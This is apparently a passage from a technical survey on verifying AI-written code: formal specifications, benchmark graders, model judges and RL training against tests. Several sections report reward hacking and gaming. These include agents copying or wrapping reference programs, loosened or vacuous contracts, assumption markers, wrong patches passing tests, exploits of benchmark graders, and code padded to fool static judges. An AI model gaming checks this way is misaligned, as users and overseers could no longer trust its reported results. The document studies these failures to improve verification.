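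The comparison also measures only behavior, so a rebuilt program could be a hundred times slower and still get full marks. Among solutions that passed at least three quarters of the tests, the median had 3 files where the original had 15. The solutions also had far fewer functions than the originals, and somewhat longer ones. METR's maintainers might well have objected to this structure, which the tests don't measure.

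If success means passing every test, a program can fail because of one small difference. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a similar benchmark developed with METR, includes gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines. The best AI-written versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, missing only one on a rarely used command for editing dates. By the strict standard they didn't solve the task, although Epoch AI considers them near-perfect.

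### Copying the reference

An agent that has to imitate a program can cheat by submitting a thin wrapper that passes every request to the original, or by finding the original source code online. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access, told them not to cheat, and had nine model judges inspect each run. For the three stronger models, a majority of the judges flagged 20–36% of tasks, nearly always for looking up source code. But the judges disagreed on 40–57% of those models' tasks, so these figures are rough. The standard version of the benchmark cuts off internet access, which is more dependable than trying to detect cheating afterwards.

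Most of these programs are open source, so a model may remember them from training even when it has no internet access. Epoch AI screened its target programs for signs of memorization. Models rebuilt several that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, which suggests that memory doesn't explain most of the results, though it may still help. Someone who only wants a working copy can use a remembered solution that passes, but memorization matters when the score is supposed to predict how an agent will do on a program it has never seen.

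### Where a rule or a reference exists

Properties are easiest to find in work that transforms well-defined data. Saving a file and loading it again should give back the same contents, and reversing a date calculation should give back the original date. Reference programs exist mainly when the new program replaces an old one, as in a translation to another programming language or an attempt to make code faster. A bug fix also has a partial reference, because the old version shows what should stay the same. For example, the old and new booking functions should agree whenever no booking lies inside another.

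A test can sometimes compare two answers even when there is no single right answer. Naziri and colleagues tested software that runs language models for many users at once. Nobody can say in advance what a model's reply should be, but under the right settings it shouldn't depend on which other requests the software is handling.

A clear rule can also be hard to check because the program doesn't show what it did. The manual for cronie, a job scheduler, explains which lines of a file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't report how it read a given line. To find out, the agent wrote 1,000 settings, the maximum allowed, and then added the line it was testing. If cronie reported an error, it had read the line as another setting.

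Jing and colleagues list kinds of bug that random inputs generally can't expose, such as faults in a screen's appearance or in the order network messages arrive. A new feature has no older program to compare it with, and if its description is vague, there may be few rules to test. For the booking emails, a program can check that each affected customer gets one message and that the times match the calendar. But no trusted program can produce a correct email to compare against, and two good emails may not share a sentence.

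## Formal verification and the problem of weak specifications

Testing a program on random inputs can always miss a bug. A proof covers every valid input, but somebody first has to state in logic what the program should do. As models get better at finding proofs, the quality of that statement matters more.

### Preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the specification next to the code, as a contract:

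```
method Merge(bookings: seq<Booking>) returns (merged: seq<Booking>)
  requires forall b <- bookings :: b.start < b.end    // precondition
  ensures SortedWithoutOverlaps(merged)               // postcondition 1
  ensures Hours(merged) == Hours(bookings)            // postcondition 2
```

The precondition requires every booking in the input to end after it starts, and the postconditions describe the output. The programmer also defines `SortedWithoutOverlaps` and `Hours` in logic.

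With only the first postcondition, Dafny would verify both a program that returns an empty list and the agent's original function without `max`. The second postcondition, that the output covers exactly the same time as the input, rules out both.

The verifier can't determine in advance how many times a loop will run, so the programmer also supplies a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the first pass and after every pass. For the booking function, it would be roughly "the merged list is sorted, has no overlaps and covers exactly the hours of the bookings processed so far". The verifier then has to prove that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postconditions once no bookings are left to process.

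### Solvers and kernels

Dafny turns each of these steps into a formula called a proof obligation. Take the joining step. The earlier booking runs from $s_1$ to $e_1$, the later one from $s_2$ to $e_2$, and the merged one ends at $m$. Because the bookings are in order and these two overlap, the obligation is

$$s_1 \le s_2 < e_1 \ \text{ and }\ s_2 < e_2 \ \implies\ [s_1, m) = [s_1, e_1) \cup [s_2, e_2),$$

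where $[s, e)$ means the time from $s$ up to $e$. Dafny passes the formula to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make the left side true and the right side false. If $m$ is $\max(e_1, e_2)$, there are none, and Z3 has proved the obligation. If $m$ is just $e_2$, the values 1–5 and 2–3 break it. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, also relies on Z3.

A solver can also fail to prove a true formula, in which case the verifier rejects a correct program. The programmer then adds hints, such as intermediate facts for the solver to prove first. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) collected 110 programs for *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, and more than half needed such hints.

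In Lean, a person or a model guides the proof with commands called tactics, which can be long and complicated programs. The tactics have to produce a complete proof in a basic formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed set of rules. Lean users don't have to trust the tactics the way Dafny and Verus users have to trust Z3, because if a bug in a tactic produces a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it.

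### What a finished proof guarantees

If $P$ is the precondition, $Q$ the postcondition and $f$ the program, a finished Dafny proof guarantees that $f$ terminates on every valid input and that

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad P(x) \implies Q(x, f(x)).$$

The guarantee assumes that the tools work. According to the notes on the *PAgE 2026 Keynote*, a user of Verus has to trust the verifier, Z3, the Rust compiler and the top-level specification. The guarantee also assumes that any outside code, such as the mail service, behaves as its contract describes. If another part of the program passes in a booking that ends before it starts, the precondition is false and the guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee covers speed and readability only if the contract mentions them.

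A proof of the formula can be empty. If no input satisfies $P$, or if every output satisfies $Q$, the formula is true for any program. Researchers call such a contract vacuous.

Verification languages also let programmers mark a claim as assumed during development and prove it later. An agent can use these markers to make an unfinished proof pass, but this is fairly easy to block because a program can search for them.

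### Models that write verified programs

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, tested whether models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification, which they call vericoding. Nine models attempted each task, usually with five tries and the checker's error messages in between. Their script rejected unproved assumptions and kept the models from editing the specification. These were the success rates in September 2025:

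| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 18% | 27% |

These models are now old, and the differences between languages don't show that one checker is stricter than another. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models were trained on a lot of Lean mathematics but little Lean code, and that Verus programs must handle machine details such as numbers too large to store.

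Their manual inspection produced the more lasting result. They read five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and source, about 120 in all. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated badly from another language. So in about a quarter of the inspected successes, the proof was valid but established something other than what the task's original author meant. The sample is small and gives every source equal weight, so the true share across the benchmark could be quite different.

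By January 2026, models could write most of the formal annotations, at least for small programs. Faria and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 110 Dafny programs that had comments and tests but no contracts. Within eight rounds of repair, the two models together produced contracts, invariants and hints that Dafny accepted for 98.2% of the programs, compared with about half on a single attempt.

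The tests in this study are unusual because Dafny checks their assertions using only the contract and ignores the body of the program. If the contract for a search function allows nonsense answers, Dafny can't prove that the function returns the right position in a test case, and the contract fails the test. This makes the 98.2% more informative than a bare acceptance rate, although a contract can still be wrong on inputs that no test covers.

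### Proofs of almost nothing

A model that writes its own contract can get a proof accepted without proving anything about the result. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system in which a model writes a Dafny program that a compiler translates to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for the short problems in HumanEval, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

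The researchers note that the 1.9% figure can mislead, because their test rejects a good postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" if the programmer writes it directly into the contract, and accepts a named one that is always true. The stronger finding is that 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had shown properties such as termination and the absence of certain crashes, but not whether the answer was right.

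HumanEval's tests passed 92.6% of the programs. The model evidently copied the form of the example in the system's prompt, which also had no postcondition. Nothing here suggests cheating, but without postconditions the acceptance rate was not evidence that the programs were correct.

Vempaty and colleagues' system requires a named specification for every component. On two Rust benchmarks, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests, though some of those failures may come from faulty tests or from the translation into Rust. The researchers also examined 1,316 verified programs that had passed the tests on the second benchmark. Only 41% met the benchmark's full requirements, which include checks of the precondition and the postcondition, so the programs were often better than their specifications.

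Completely vacuous contracts seem to be rare when models are explicitly asked to write contracts. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 7,081 programs that Verus had accepted, with contracts written by five models in four systems. About 1.5% had a precondition that no input satisfies or a postcondition that every output satisfies. Contracts that leave out one essential condition are more common. In one example, a function has to return a shortest list from a collection. The contract requires the right length but doesn't require the list to be in the collection, so if the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], the contract accepts [9].

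Wang and colleagues checked whether each contract was vacuous, ran it on example inputs and outputs, and tried to prove it equivalent to a reference contract. Only 42.3% of the accepted programs passed all three checks. The other 57.7% were not necessarily wrong. A few had incomplete checks, and more than half of the flagged contracts had only failed an equivalence proof, which may just mean that the solver stopped without reaching an answer. For about 24% of the accepted programs, there was firmer evidence of a problem, either a concrete counterexample or a proof that the contract was vacuous.

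Even the firmer evidence depends on the reference contracts, which have faults too. The researchers reviewed 61 of the 762 references that looked suspicious and found probable defects in 36. One reference, for a function that finds the smallest element of an array, didn't require the answer to be in the array. Eleven model-written contracts failed the comparison because they did require it. After the researchers added the missing condition to the reference, ten of them matched.

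### Running a specification on examples

A program can test a specification much as it tests code, by supplying an input and an output and checking whether the specification accepts the pair. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) modified Verus to allow such tests and used it on 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Agents read each problem and wrote a precondition and a postcondition. The tests included "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break each other's solutions.

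Their illustration is a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, with −1 as the answer if the number is absent. A specification can go wrong here in four ways:

- The precondition requires each number to be larger than the last, which excludes valid lists such as 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A program that fails on repeated numbers could then still pass.
- The precondition doesn't require the list to be sorted. A correct program may then fail to verify, because it would have to work on unsorted lists as well.
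- The postcondition doesn't allow −1, so it rejects a correct program.
- The postcondition accepts any position of the number, so it accepts a program that returns the last 20 instead of the first.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other frontier models did so for 51–58% and open models for 21–26%. Agents often got the specification wrong for problems they could solve in code. The hacks caught errors that the official contest tests missed, so 77.8% is probably an overestimate too. A model judge that read the specifications missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

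*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) reported much lower scores, between 1% and 28%, for specifications in the proof assistant Rocq. But the test counted a specification as accepting an example only if a model could prove that it did, and the difficulty of completing proofs limited the scores. The best model completed the proofs for only 30% of specifications that experts had written and cross-checked. A successful proof is reliable evidence about a specification, but a failed attempt could mean that the specification is wrong or that the model couldn't find the proof.

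Examples cover only some inputs. In Wang and colleagues' study, Verus could prove equivalence to the reference for 63% of the contracts that passed every example.

### When two verified programs disagree

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) presents a way to get firm evidence about a specification without examples of correct answers. It defines a specification as weak if two programs can both verify against it but return different outputs for the same valid input, and as strong if each valid input has only one possible output.

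To show that a specification is weak, their tool makes small changes to the program, keeps the altered versions that Dafny still verifies, and runs them on random valid inputs until one gives a different output from the original. In one benchmark, a function computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but its only postcondition is that the result isn't negative. The tool replaced the whole function with one that returns 0, and Dafny verified it. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

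To show that a specification is strong, the tool writes a small program that calls the function twice with the same input, then uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny uses only the contract to reason about a call, so the proof succeeds only if the contract allows only one result for each input.

Even with both postconditions, the booking contract is weak by this definition, because a program could still return the same hours as separate one-hour bookings. Adding a postcondition that no two output bookings touch would leave exactly one possible output. But it would also require the program to merge 1–3 and 3–5, which the company never asked for, and the agent's corrected function would fail this postcondition.

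Silva and colleagues classified 3,910 Dafny functions from two benchmarks and found 3,323 weak specifications (85%) and 587 strong ones. That share doesn't estimate how often specifications are weak in general, because the makers of the larger benchmark had asked a model to write one strong and one weak specification for each problem. The errors in the existing labels are more informative. Of the 359 specifications in the larger benchmark that were labelled strong and could be compared directly, 70% were weak. People had labelled the smaller benchmark more accurately, but they had still called weak specifications strong for 19 of 218 functions.

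A strong specification can still be the wrong one. For example, "the result is always 0" allows only one output, even if the task calls for a different one. In the smaller benchmark, Silva and colleagues found one specification that allowed exactly one output for each input, but not the output the task description asked for.

Some good specifications are weak on purpose. Faria and colleagues' search function may return any position of the number, so in the list 1, 4, 4, 6 both positions of the 4 are correct. Agarwal and colleagues' task requires the leftmost position, so the same postcondition would be an error there. A contract for a route planner may accept any shortest route. Requiring a particular one would needlessly reject good programs, much as the hidden tests in SWE-bench rejected patches that used a different function name. DafnyCert can establish that a specification leaves a choice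 open, but whether that choice should be open depends on what the user wants.

### Mathematics has shorter specifications

In mathematics, the specification is the theorem, and it is often short and already familiar to many experts. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, describes how fast the work grows when two n-by-n matrices get larger: the best methods take about $n^{\omega}$ arithmetic operations. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that ω is at most 9/4, one of the papers in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). In November, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, it added a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalized in Lean. The whole claim is

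$$\omega = \tfrac{9}{4}.$$

A reader who wants to know what Lean has checked needs to read this statement and the definitions behind it, but not the proof. Mathematicians had used the definition of ω for decades before any model worked on the problem, so there was little room to adjust it to make the proof easier.

The same goes for the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It says roughly that waves can focus very sharply only briefly, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment than at the worst one. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and that a Lean version of the proof followed a day later. The formal statement needs more definitions than ω does, but specialists can compare it with a conjecture they have studied for 35 years.

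A proof checker verifies only what somebody has formalized. OpenAI warns in its notes on the October collection that some of the results without a Lean version "could have issues". For its December papers on four-dimensional spheres, Lean accepted a proof that one exotic sphere exists, a space with the topology of the ordinary sphere but a different smooth structure. That is enough to disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. But GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the six manuscripts make claims beyond the Lean proof, including that there are infinitely many such spheres.

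Formal specifications for software rarely have the advantage of being familiar. The booking contract is new and applies to one company, and only one person may read it before an agent starts work on it. Even in mathematics, people still have to check the formal statement. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about another of OpenAI's Lean-checked results, which disproved a well-known hypothesis about how hard some computing problems are.

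### Gaming moves to the specification

Proof is probably the hardest check to game if the specification is fixed and correct. An agent can game other checks by memorising test cases, suppressing an analyser's warnings or writing something that a model judge overrates. To get an incorrect program past a proof checker, it needs a bug in the checker or an assumption that nobody notices.

Repeated attempts don't weaken the check either. Silva and colleagues had a Claude agent produce the evidence for 336 of the 340 functions their tool couldn't classify. The agent could retry without limit, but a separate program accepted a submission only if the original code and contract were unchanged, there were no unproved assumptions, and Dafny verified the result again. The program accepted 279 on the first try and the rest within ten.

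The specification is usually neither fixed nor known to be right. An agent that writes its own contract can raise its acceptance rate by loosening the contract, which makes it easier to prove. Wang and colleagues saw something similar even without training pressure. With GPT-4o, a system called AutoVerus would rank above a rival called StarVerus on acceptance alone, with 77.0% of its programs accepted against 73.4%. But in about 13% of AutoVerus's contracts, every possible output satisfied the postcondition, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

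Specifications written by experts can have gaps too. IronFleet is a set of distributed systems that researchers built in Dafny and proved correct. Silva and colleagues describe how another team found that one of its specifications didn't require the system to carry out each request only once. The original program did this anyway. The team made a small change that disabled its check for repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. An agent optimising such a system for speed could make the same change without intending to cheat.

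So someone still has to judge whether the contract specifies the right behavior. This can be much less work than reading the code, since the booking contract is four lines long and stays the same however the agent rewrites the function. But Bursuc and colleagues note that a formal specification sometimes just repeats the algorithm, and then it is about as hard to check as the program.

Examples can make the job easier for people who don't read logic. The rental company could approve two: "1–5 and 2–3 become 1–5" and "1–3 and 3–5 stay separate". Dafny can then check whether the contract alone implies both answers, as it did with the tests in Faria and colleagues' study. The booking contract above would fail on the second example because it allows 1–3 and 3–5 to be either merged or kept separate, and the company would learn that it had to choose.

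## Computer tasks: inspecting the final state or judging from screenshots

Many agents operate software by looking at a screen, clicking and typing. Their work leaves traces in files, databases and settings. In a state check, a program queries these traces after the run and compares them with what the task required. Alternatively, a model judge can read the agent's action log and look at screenshots from the run.

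### One spreadsheet under both checks

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, present 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs, each with a state check. In one of them, the agent opens a workbook with 20 sales records and adds a column of commission rates: 10% for monthly sales above 20,000, 8% for sales of at least 10,000, and 5% otherwise. The task requires a formula, so a correct entry for the first record is

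```
=IF(C2>20000, 10%, IF(C2>=10000, 8%, 5%))
```

If the first record has sales of 24,000, the cell shows 10%. It would also show 10% if the agent had typed that number, but then the rate wouldn't change when somebody corrected the sales figure.

The state check reads the cell from the workbook and checks whether it contains an IF formula with the expected result, so it catches a number typed in place of the formula. A judge looking at a screenshot sees 10% in both cases, unless the cell was selected and the formula bar shows its contents. The log records what the agent typed, but the judge has to find the right entry among dozens of steps.

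A state check can still be too weak or too strict. If the agent writes `C2>10000` instead of `C2>=10000`, all 20 results are correct unless a record has sales of exactly 10,000, so a check that only compares results may pass the wrong formula. A check that requires the exact formula text above would reject a correct formula that tests the lowest rate first.

Most state checks also test only the end of the run. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) makes this criticism of OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. An agent that mistakenly emailed the workbook to a customer could still pass every check on the commission column, but a judge reading the log might notice the email.

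### 113 tasks against 95

Wei and colleagues had people grade completed runs of 120 tasks, then graded the same runs with the state checks and with a model judge. The state checks matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the judge matched it on 95. The difference was much smaller on single checklist items, where the state checks agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge agreed 92.2% of the time.

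Small differences per item add up because a task passes only if every item does. Tasks in the benchmark have about seven items on average. If errors were independent, the share of tasks with no error on any item would be

$$0.973^7 \approx 0.83 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.922^7 \approx 0.57.$$

Both graders did better than that on whole tasks, probably because errors cluster in the same runs and because an error on one item doesn't matter when the run fails anyway.

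The state checks had been repaired, however. Before the repairs, they agreed with people on 85.2% of the same 120 tasks, or about 102. They then led the judge by only about 7 tasks, which could be chance, compared with 18 after the repairs.

Wei and colleagues used a model judge to help find and repair faulty state checks. They ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the checks' verdicts with the model's. The verdicts differed in 159 runs. The researchers traced 76 of these disagreements to errors in the checks, and an automatic procedure repaired 68 of those errors. In one case, an agent had correctly tagged three photographs in the program darktable, but the check looked for the tags in the wrong database file and treated the resulting error message as proof that they were missing.

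*SCALECUA* (2026) reports similar accuracy for another set of automatically generated checks, which agreed with experts on 82.5% of 160 runs. Even with access to the files, a check evidently isn't accurate until somebody has found its mistakes.

The judge in Wei and colleagues' comparison also had less evidence. It used the log to choose promising steps, then scored the screenshots from those steps. It could ask for more screenshots, but it couldn't open the files. In one example, the agent typed "alpha beta" into a single cell when the task called for the two words in adjacent cells. The two results look almost the same on screen, but a model that could open the workbook might have caught the error. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the quality of the grader from the quality of its evidence.

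The choice of tasks also favored checking by program. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks because at least one criterion needed visual judgment, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. They had already filtered the proposed tasks for results that a program could inspect, so the number left out doesn't measure how rare such criteria are in ordinary work.

### Good answers that a rule rejects

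Many web tasks end in an answer, which the check compares with a reference answer. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 runs from five sets of web tasks. Of the runs that the tasks' rule-based checks passed, 83.8% were successful, but the checks rejected 44.1% of all successful runs. One task was to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and failed because the check accepted only the park's name.

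The 12 model judges in the study had the opposite weakness of accepting too many failed runs. The most precise judge accepted 83% of the successful runs, but 30% of the runs it accepted were failures. These judges used models that are now old.

The false rejects also changed the order of the agents. On WebArena, one of the five sets, the results were:

| Agent | Success according to experts | Success according to rules |
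|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |

Rule-based scoring lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 24 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by only 4, which put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o. Rankings on SWE-bench can change in the same way if correct solutions from some agents are rejected more often than those from others.

The experts' labels are also open to dispute. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 30 runs that the experts had called successful and considered 8 to be failures. Some of the rules' apparent false rejects may therefore have been correct.

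A more recent audit found fewer errors, though it measured something different. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that benchmarks had recorded as failures. In 16 of them (10.7%) the agent had completed the task, and in another 7 the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. The checks had wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs on WebArena and 8 of 57 on OSWorld, but none of 24 on WorkArena, where programs check records in business software. These samples are small, and they include no passed runs, so the audit could not measure false accepts.

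Careful design can prevent many false rejects. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) set 231 goals on copies of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Their checks treat "13th" and "thirteen" as the same number but don't find "10" inside "100". The shop issues a confirmation code after each order, so a program can check a purchase by comparing text. For each goal, a language model drafted a check along with three correct answers and three near misses. A second model then looked for answers the check would wrongly accept or reject. The finished check also had to reject the correct answers to other goals.

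These programs cover 229 of the 231 goals. The other two need a subjective comparison, so a model judge, GPT-5.1, grades them. Ishmam and Marino applied both graders to a set of runs collected for training, and the graders agreed on 99.87% of them, apparently all but one of 768.

The judge had passed 98.57% of those runs, though, so a program that passed everything would have agreed with it almost as often. Kappa is still about 0.95, but that figure depends on only 11 failed runs. The agent in these runs had also received the correct answers in advance, which probably made wrong answers and unusual wordings rare. Both graders compared the agent's final answer with a reference, so their agreement doesn't show how reliable judging from screenshots is.

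### What the judge can see

Part of the gap between programs and judges comes from access to evidence. Dong and colleagues had two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, review the 150 failed runs with and without screenshots. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of GPT-5.5's verdicts and 13 of Claude's. The number of wrongly failed runs identified fell from 14 to 8 for GPT-5.5 and from 10 to 6 for Claude.

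More evidence doesn't always help, because the judge has to find the relevant part. When Lù and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small model, the final screenshot, 64.5% of the runs it accepted were successful. Adding a text description of the page's structure lowered that share to 62.1%.

Rosset and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, built a judge that rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and then examines the best few for each one. They compared it with the judge from an older benchmark, WebVoyager, which looks at up to 30 screenshots together. These are the results on 106 runs that outside reviewers had labelled:

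| Judge | False accepts | False rejects | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's, with GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's, with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| The new judge, with GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

Switching to the stronger model accounts for about half of the gain in kappa on these runs, although Rosset and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the design rather than the model. The choice of screenshots explains only part of the rest, because the design also includes better rubrics, which they roughly estimate produced about half of the improvement during development. The new judge still rejects almost a third of successful runs.

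The human reviewers had missed evidence too. After reading the new judge's reasons, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have changed some verdicts because the reasons sounded persuasive, but the reasons also included specific failures that they could check.

Newer judges do better, but visual evidence remains harder for them. In *EVIDENT* (2026), three recent judges matched human labels on 88–92% of 126 runs. Two of them agreed with people less often on English-language tasks, some of which depended on icons, images and layout. An agent's own account of its work can also mislead a judge into accepting a failed run as a success.

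### Web pages that somebody has to use

A web page built by an agent has to look right and respond properly to clicks, and there is no single correct page to compare it with. The Qwen team rewards models for passing tests on other coding tasks. *The Verification Horizon* describes the team's experiments with model judges for web pages.

Its static judge receives the page's source code and several screenshots, and scores a checklist that averages 26 items. The screenshots show what the page looks like, including some sections that are normally hidden, but not what happens when a user clicks a button. The judge's instructions therefore say that dynamic behavior "can only be verified via code".

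On 671 tasks, this judge ranked eight models much as people did, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual head-to-head comparisons. (Random choices between two pages would agree half the time, so ties probably count as a third outcome.) The rankings can still be close because errors on single pages can cancel out when a model's score is averaged over hundreds of pages.

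When the Qwen team trained models with judges that didn't operate the web pages they scored, the models wrote more and more CSS and JavaScript, the code for a page's appearance and behavior. This raised their scores without a matching improvement in the pages, probably because such a judge has to infer from the code whether a feature works. Code for a menu that never opens can look much like code for one that does, so each added feature could earn credit whether or not it worked.

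The interactive judge gets evidence of what the page does. First, a model reads the checklist and a description of the page and lists actions to perform, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen. The judge then scores frames from the recording, along with the source code. Code that does nothing doesn't affect the recording, though the judge can still read it. In training, this judge led to higher test scores than the two static alternatives, and code length remained stable.

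The Qwen team also used the interactive judge to choose among four versions of each page, then trained an intermediate version of one of its models on the chosen pages. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545, so it would be expected to beat its earlier version in about 55% of comparisons. Rescoring the same recordings typically moved ratings by about 10 points, so the 36-point gain is larger than the scoring noise.

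These figures compare the model before and after the extra training, so they don't show how much a static judge's choices would have helped. The interactive judge also scores the automated benchmark, so the human evaluation is the stronger evidence.

The planning model writes all its actions before the browser carries out any of them, so it can't investigate an unexpected result, such as a form returning an error. The Qwen team accepted this limitation because letting a model choose each step after seeing the previous result would cost more, and its mistakes could accumulate.

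## Training coding agents against tests

Developers train coding agents largely with the same kind of tests that benchmarks use to score them. Training uses the test results to update the model, not just to score an attempt, so an error in the tests can change how the model works on later tasks.

### How test results become a reward

Developers can turn GitHub pull requests into training tasks using a method similar to SWE-bench's. The pipeline in *The Verification Horizon* does this automatically. It checks that the tests detect the bug, but not that they match the task description.

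An attempt usually earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, and the training algorithm, like GRPO, compares it with other attempts at the same task. In the version that Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, use, attempt *j* out of *n* gets the advantage

$$A_j = R_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j} R_k,$$

which is its own reward minus the average reward of the others. A positive advantage makes the steps of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

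Suppose an agent tries to fix the booking function eight times and two patches pass. Each passing patch gets 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86, and each failing patch gets −2/7 ≈ −0.29. If one of the passing patches returns the right answer only for the pair of bookings in the test, it also gets 0.86.

If all eight patches pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The average squared advantage is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where *p* is the chance that an attempt passes, so it is largest when half the attempts pass. At a pass rate of 5%, it is about a fifth of that maximum. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach the same 50% figure by three other measures.

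Rewarding the share of tests passed, the obvious way to learn from harder tasks, can favor an agent that does nothing over one that fixes the bug. Most tests in a typical suite check that old features still work. With 98 such tests and 2 for the new fix, an agent that changes nothing scores 0.98, while one that fixes the bug but breaks three old tests scores 0.97. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on the raw pass rate, its performance quickly collapsed.

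The paper's method groups tests that the same patches pass, and gives more weight to groups that many kinds of patch fail. Tests that every patch passes get no weight. On SWE-bench Verified, the starting model solved 26.0% of tasks in a single attempt. Training with the all-or-nothing reward raised this to 34.6%, and training with the weighted reward raised it to 38.3%. The weights come entirely from the test results, so this reward still can't measure anything the tests leave out.

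### Why a good measure can be a bad reward

Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts use a shortcut that always passes, and half of its honest attempts pass. Only about 2% of the accepted patches come from the shortcut, so the tests look accurate enough for a benchmark. But the shortcut passes twice as often as honest work, so training favors it. If each round of training doubled the odds that the agent uses the shortcut, its share of attempts would rise from 1% to 91% in ten rounds. (The growth would slow down if the honest attempts were improving too.)

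*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the general mechanism with a small artificial model. Some actions had an extra trait, but the reward depended only on an action's quality. The trait became more common when it tended to occur in high-quality actions and less common when it tended to occur in low-quality ones. A trait that no action had at the start could not spread. The same should apply to shortcuts, so a check can seem safe early in training simply because the model hasn't yet found a way around it.

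Stronger models are better at getting wrong code past the same tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests for 49 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8% over three runs. The standard for a wrong patch was loose, since it only had to behave differently from the developers' fix on at least one input. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes, the figures were 8.2% and 21.8%. The models also had the advantage of seeing the failing tests and part of the real fix. Still, a false-accept rate measured with one model is evidently a poor guide to the rate for the next. Benchmarks can be just as vulnerable. According to Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*,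 an agent built to exploit weaknesses in grading got perfect or nearly perfect scores on at least six of eight well-known agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

Wrong patches also get into training data when nobody is attacking the tests. Rajan examined 873 patches that an earlier project had used to train a coding model because they passed their tests. None was identical to the reference fix, and 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from it on an input that the issue describes. A model reviewer judged 60 of those (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong and most of the rest to differ only in harmless ways, such as the order of items in a list. A second model counted 88 wrong fixes, and no person checked either model's labels.

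### What tests, judges and people each lack

In a general argument based on problems like these, the Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* lists three properties that a training reward needs. Scalability means it can grade the enormous number of attempts that training requires at an acceptable cost. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent it reflects. Robustness means its grades stay correct on unusual inputs and under pressure from a model learning to score well.

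According to the paper, each common check has two of three properties: scalability, faithfulness to what the user wants, and robustness to exploitation. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. Model judges are scalable and can consider much more of it, but a model in training learns to exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust, but there aren't enough experts.

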